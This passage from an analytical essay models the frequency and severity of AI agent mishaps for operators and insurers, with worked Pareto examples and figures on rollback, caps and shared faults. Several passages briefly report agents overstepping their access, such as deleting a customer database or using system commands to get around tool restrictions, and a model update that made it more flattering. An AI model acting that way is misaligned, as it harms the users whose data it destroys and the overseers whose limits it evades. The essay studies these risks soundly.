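Because there is so little direct evidence, the case for a heavy tail rests mainly on how mishaps cause damage. Suppose a loss is the product of three independent lognormal variables: records within reach, value per record and time until someone notices. If about two thirds of the values of each variable lie within a factor of 3.3 of its median, each has a σ of about 1.2, and their product is lognormal with a σ of about 2.1. Roughly one loss in 2,000 would then exceed 100 times the mean.

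The $2,400 cloud bill shows the effect of time. If the developer had checked after a month, the same mistake would have cost about $400. PocketOS shows the effect of access, since a token intended for web domains could also be used to delete customer data. An operator with thousands of agents probably has a few with access to something extremely valuable, and the average agent's access is a poor guide to theirs.

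The factors may not be independent either. An agent with broad access can often reach the backups, so the largest deletions may also be the hardest to reverse. That would make the tail heavier than calculated.

Shared models are another source of large losses for insurers. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of the models that agents run on. A defect at one provider could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. They forecast that agent losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control the worst cases, though this forecast is not based on loss data.

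### What rollback and spending caps can limit

Many agent errors happen inside computer systems that can keep earlier versions of their data. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less attention from the user.

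Rollback does not necessarily make a tail lighter. Suppose it completely reverses 60 percent of losses, whatever their size. The exceedance rate then falls by 60 percent at every level, but α stays the same. With α = 1.5, the single-loss estimate of an extreme quantile falls by about 46 percent. If rollback works well for small losses but often fails for large ones, the remaining losses are fewer but have a heavier tail.

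Some losses also can't be rolled back. Leaks of secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, and restoring a file doesn't help once someone has copied a password. Restrictions on agents can fail too. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents could use ordinary system commands to get around limits on their built-in file tools.

A spending cap sets a maximum on an agent's cloud bill, so the bill cannot have an unlimited tail. If each agent can spend at most $1,000 a month, a total far above that requires many agents or many months. But a shared fault could make 1,000 agents reach their caps together, at a cost of $1 million. The cap must also be low enough to take effect. The $2,400 bill built up at about $400 a month, so a limit of $1,000 a month would not have stopped it. No spending cap would have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed no budget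 to delete the database.

Backups can similarly cap losses from deletion, but only if the agent cannot delete them. A company that copies its data every night to an account no agent can access should lose at most about a day's data, plus the cost of restoring the rest. If the backups share a credential with the live database, the company may have no such cap, and a log of small errors would look the same with or without it.

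## 2026: estimating serious AI agent losses from error counts

Two operators can log the same number of small errors even if only one of them keeps its backups where no agent can delete them. Splitting the exceedance rate into three factors shows why the log looks the same:

losses above x a year = actions a year × harmful errors per action × chance that an error costs more than x

The product of the first two factors is λ, the average number of mishaps a year. The third factor is the probability that a single mishap's loss exceeds a given threshold, so multiplying all three gives the single-loss approximation, with λ split into two factors.

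An error log measures λ. If the operator also knows how many actions its agents took, it can work out harmful errors per action. But a log that only counts errors gives no information about the third factor, however long the log is.

In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) argues that an insurer should ask what authority a company has given its agents, not just whether it uses AI. The same model may be a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much larger one inside a payment system. Zhu expects greater autonomy to affect both how often claims occur and how much they cost, but an error count would reflect only the change in frequency.

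### A fleet with 10,000 mishaps a year

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of agents takes 1 billion actions a year and makes one harmful error per 100,000 actions. That is 10,000 mishaps a year. Suppose also that their costs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a scale of $500:

P(X > x) = (1 + x/500)^(−1.2)

The tail index of 1.2 is an assumption, although it lies within the range reported for bank losses. Half of the mishaps cost less than about $390, but the mean cost is $2,500, so the mean total is $25 million a year.

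| Cost of a mishap | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| Any amount | 10,000 |
| Above $10,000 | 259 |
| Above $100,000 | 17 |
| Above $1 million | 1.1 |
| Above $10 million | 0.07 |
| Above $50 million | 0.01 |

The last row gives the single-loss estimate of the 99 percent quantile, the total that the fleet should exceed in one year in 100. The estimate is about $50 million. The mean correction for ordinary losses raises it to $75 million, or to $72.5 million if losses are capped at $50 million when calculating the mean.

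### Changing one thing at a time

The next table changes the fleet in several ways. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Mishaps a year | Mean total | Single-loss 99% quantile | With mean correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Prevent every mishap under $10,000 | 259 | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Halve mishaps of every size | 5,000 | 12.5 | 28 | 41 |
| Double the cost of every mishap | 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
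| Make 1% of mishaps 100 times as costly | 10,000 | 50 | 142 | 192 |

Preventing every mishap under $10,000 removes 97 percent of mishaps and 35 percent of the expected loss. The single-loss quantile stays at $50 million because the fleet has as many huge losses as before. The corrected quantile falls by 12 percent, since there are fewer ordinary losses to add to the huge one.

Halving all errors equally prevents far fewer mishaps than the other program but cuts the single-loss quantile by 44 percent. An operator that judged the two programs by the number of errors prevented would prefer the one that reduces losses less in extreme years.

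Wider permissions could produce the last two rows. The cost of every mishap might double if all agents gained access to more valuable data. In the final row, only the agents behind 1 percent of mishaps gained access to something much more valuable, such as a production database. The quantile nearly triples, but the number of mishaps does not change.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes how automation can improve average performance while worsening the tail. In the paper's example, an AI-driven robot takes over picking in a warehouse. An analyst starts with a distribution for ordinary robotic picking, then adds a small probability ε that a failure comes from a separate heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε at first, and the analyst revises it as data arrive.

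In a similar mixture, a few much costlier mishaps can cancel the benefit of a lower error count. Suppose a new model halves the fleet's mishaps to 5,000, which lowers the single-loss quantile to $28 million. If 20 of those are 100 times as costly as they would have been, the quantile returns to $50 million, even though the error log records 50 percent fewer mishaps.

### When the count is useful

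An operator can learn little about major errors in extreme years from minor ones if it doesn't know the severity distribution, or if that distribution changes. A fleet with 10,000 mishaps could have a single-loss quantile of $50 million or $142 million, and the operator couldn't tell which from the error count.

Preventing small mishaps does lower the mean annual loss. Mishaps under $10,000 cost this fleet about $8.8 million a year, so an operator that halves them saves about $4.4 million. That saving is fairly predictable, even if halving small mishaps does nothing to prevent a $50 million loss.

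It is also wrong when the share of serious errors is known and stable. In the fleet, one mishap in about 145,000 costs more than $10 million. If that share stays fixed, as the accident pyramid assumes, doubling the number of mishaps doubles the expected number of such losses.

The single-loss quantile depends on the total number of mishaps, so it can rise even when the error rate per action falls. Suppose the fleet's use grows 20-fold over two years while harmful errors per action fall by 80 percent, roughly in line with the indexes compiled by Trout and colleagues. The fleet would then have 40,000 mishaps a year. With the same severity distribution, the single-loss quantile would rise from $50 million to $159 million.

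Recording costs as well as counts would help. After one year, the operator could estimate α from the 259 mishaps above $10,000. Even if the operator already knew the scale and the type of curve, a 95 percent confidence interval for α would run from about 1.07 to 1.37 in a typical year. These values give quantiles of $140 million and $18 million, respectively. Ten years of records would narrow the range of quantiles to between $36 million and $69 million.

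But ten years of comparable records may be impossible to collect. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. As operators give agents longer and more consequential tasks, costs from several years ago may no longer be a good guide to future costs.

### What a clean record proves

Many operators will have a long list of mishaps but no serious loss. If each mishap independently has probability p of being serious, the chance that none of n mishaps is serious is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n.

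Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that no trial participant has experienced and warns that zero cases do not prove a treatment harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Suppose the fleet has 10,000 mishaps in a year and none causes a loss above $10 million. The upper bound on the share of mishaps that cause such a loss is then 3 in 10,000, or three a year. The true rate in the example is 0.07 a year, so a year without such a loss does not rule out a rate 43 times as high.

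The number of mishaps cancels out of this calculation, so a fleet with a million trivial mishaps and no serious loss would also have an upper bound of three serious losses a year. Only more time, or data from similar fleets, lowers the bound. Ten years without a serious loss reduce it to 0.3 a year, and reaching 0.07 takes about 43 such years.

The bound is not an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs recommends the rule for some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. Using the rule this way can make an effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is.

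A record can also look clean because nobody has noticed the damage yet. In the file-damage reports studied by Zhong and colleagues, where the time of discovery was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of cases and only later in 10 percent. An operator should therefore treat the most recent months of a clean record with some caution.

Testing before deployment faces the same limit. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that compares interfaces between agents and networks, plans its tests using the rule of three, which requires a few hundred runs without damage to show that the damage rate is below 1 percent. A rate of 1 percent per action would mean 10 million harmful errors a year in the hypothetical fleet. Showing that losses above $10 million occur no more than 0.07 times a year would take about 43 billion clean test actions.

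*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bound on the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. Testers update the bound as they continue testing and can stop once the chance of a new failure falls below a chosen threshold. They could not fix a useful bound in advance without further assumptions, because unseen failures might be spread across a huge number of rare types.

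This method estimates the probability of a new failure, not its cost. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring could be a misspelled name or a deleted customer database. To estimate extreme losses, the operator would still need to know what new failures could cost.

### Limiting the cost of each mishap

The count matters much more when each loss is reliably capped. Suppose the operator restricts access so that no mishap can cost more than $1 million. Without the restriction, about 1.1 mishaps a year would cost more than that, so losses at the cap are common.

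The next table compares the mean-corrected estimates for uncapped losses with approximate quantiles for capped losses, in millions of dollars. The quantiles come from the mean, variance and higher moments of the capped losses.

| 99% quantile | No cap | $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Original fleet | 75 | 24 |
| After preventing every mishap under $10,000 | 66 | 15 |
| After halving mishaps of every size | 41 | 13 |

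Preventing small mishaps lowers the quantile by 37 percent with the cap and by 12 percent without it. The mean total with the cap is $19.5 million, so ordinary losses make up most of the total even at the one-in-100-year level.

Suppose instead that a much higher cap limits each agent loss to $10 million, and the operator worries about a year in which total losses are $25 million above average. Reaching that total would usually take at least three large losses, as in the model of a reinsured insurer in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks* (2016). Halving the number of mishaps of every size would therefore make such a year about one-eighth as likely, rather than half as likely. *Efficient Rare-Event Simulation for Multiple Jump Events in Regularly Varying Random Walks* (2017) gives a way to estimate these small probabilities by simulation.

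*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) describes a similar structure in software subscriptions, where a provider limits how much each customer can use. Any customer cost that would have exceeded the cap equals the cap instead. If customers are independent, the total also becomes more predictable relative to its mean as their number grows. But the sum of the caps is a very loose upper bound on the total. For the fleet, 10,000 mishaps at $1 million each would cost $10 billion, over 400 times the capped quantile.

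Gomes also points out that capped data don't show how large losses would have been without the cap. An operator that raised its agents' spending limits could not use old bills to predict the new tail.

An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays but does not cap the damage. Trout and colleagues report that current AI policies have limits of up to $50 million. If the fleet had a policy with a $50 million limit and a mishap cost $80 million, the operator would have to pay the other $30 million.

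### One fault that causes 200,000 errors

Caps on individual losses offer much less protection when many agents make the same error. Suppose a faulty update causes 200,000 errors of $500 each before the operator withdraws it, for a total loss of $100 million. The fleet takes about 2.7 million actions a day, so this could happen in one day if about one action in 14 failed.

If the operator expects such an update once in 50 years, it should add a $100 million event with a rate of 0.02 a year. The rest of the fleet's mishaps produce a loss above $90 million about once in 200 years. Including the faulty update raises the frequency of such losses to once in 40 years, and the 99 percent quantile of the yearly total rises above $120 million.

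The error count from previous years could not have predicted the update. A live count could still limit the damage, because the fleet normally has about 27 mishaps a day and a jump to thousands would be obvious. The benefit would depend on how quickly the operator could stop the agents.

Insurers cannot remove this risk by covering more fleets if they all share the fault. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model each customer's loss as ordinary in most years but systemic in a fraction q of years, when all customers are affected together. As the number of customers grows, the variance of their average loss approaches

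q(1 − q) × (mean systemic loss − mean ordinary loss)²

With q = 0.02 and a difference of $100 million, the standard deviation of the average loss stays at about $14 million per fleet, however many fleets the insurer covers. The formula requires finite variances, which the hypothetical fleet's uncapped losses do not have. An insurer's payments would have finite variance if its policies had limits.

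Trout and colleagues cite one change that reached many users, a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering and that the company withdrew after about a week. They note two partial protections: providers offer several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

They also suggest that AI policies state whether, for example, similar false outputs caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss, because older tests based on time and physical location are hard to apply to software.

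### What insurers could measure

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's features, the sector and the risk that many customers have losses at once. The first three terms match the three factors in the exceedance rate, but the formula uses them to calculate an expected loss.

| Factor | Proposed measurement |
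|---|---|
| Actions a year | Usage data, such as the number of calls to a model |
| Harmful errors per action | Tests of the agent under expected working conditions |
| Severity | Costs of past incidents, and red teaming to find the worst outcomes |

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Trout and colleagues argue that it can show the upper end of severity, such as the most sensitive data an agent could leak. This is more relevant to extreme losses than another year of error counts. But red teaming doesn't show how often failures will happen, and if testers find no route to a serious loss, one may still exist.

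They also want underwriters to ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, what it can access, and whether the company can show that its rollback procedures work. These questions are directly about how severe a loss could be, and an insurer can ask them before any loss has occurred.

Xu and colleagues put similar information into a score for each agent run. They rate how hard each action is to reverse, from 0 to 1:

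| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file with saved versions | 0.10 |
| Writing to a file without saved versions | 0.60 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The score is this rating multiplied by a weighted sum of other features, including how much the action could affect. A read-only action therefore scores zero, however many files it covers. Xu and colleagues then combine the run's score with the value of the customer's assets, which averages $2,000 for read-only customers and $250,000 for financial customers.

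In their example, an agent repairs a program and updates a production database in ten steps. Eight steps only read or check something and score zero. The database update, which would be just one of ten steps in a count of actions, raises the estimated probability of failure from 6 to 23 percent. The expected loss for the whole run is $6,453.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?* that reversibility is difficult to classify. They rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale they developed. The tools' own labels disagreed with these ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched theirs. They also found in experiments that recovery depends on whether someone saved the earlier state and on what changed afterwards, so a tool's label alone is not enough to tell whether an action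 can be undone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 calls that agents made to tools through its public API. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex.

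If the hypothetical fleet had the same share of irreversible actions, it would take 8 million irreversible actions a year. If errors were equally common in reversible and irreversible actions, about 80 of its 10,000 mishaps would be irreversible. Those 80 deserve more attention than the other 9,920, but not all of them are serious, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. Anthropic's figures also come from one provider and rely on its own model's classifications. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

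Xu and colleagues tested whether their scores could help set prices and prevent losses. In a simulated portfolio, the scores reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. That improvement is probably optimistic, because the simulation generated the agents' actions from the same failure probabilities that the scores were meant to estimate. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score predicted failure only modestly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.637 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

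Reviewing or isolating selected runs reduced the largest losses, but more accurate prices did not. On 1,000 real coding runs with estimated costs, these interventions lowered the average loss in the worst 5 percent by 72 percent. The method intervened in 18.8 percent of runs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to intervene in 51.3 percent to achieve the same reduction.

That result concerns much smaller losses than the fleet's one-in-100-year total, since the worst 5 percent of the fleet's mishaps begin at about $5,600. The study's costs also came from scenarios based on public incidents, because no history of insurance claims for agents was available. An expert audit left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts.

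Their mathematical result also assumes a maximum possible loss. If everything else stays the same, the number of comparable runs it requires grows with the fourth power of that maximum, so doubling the maximum requires 16 times as many runs. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their method to agents with defined tasks and permissions and advise against using it to price general-purpose agents.
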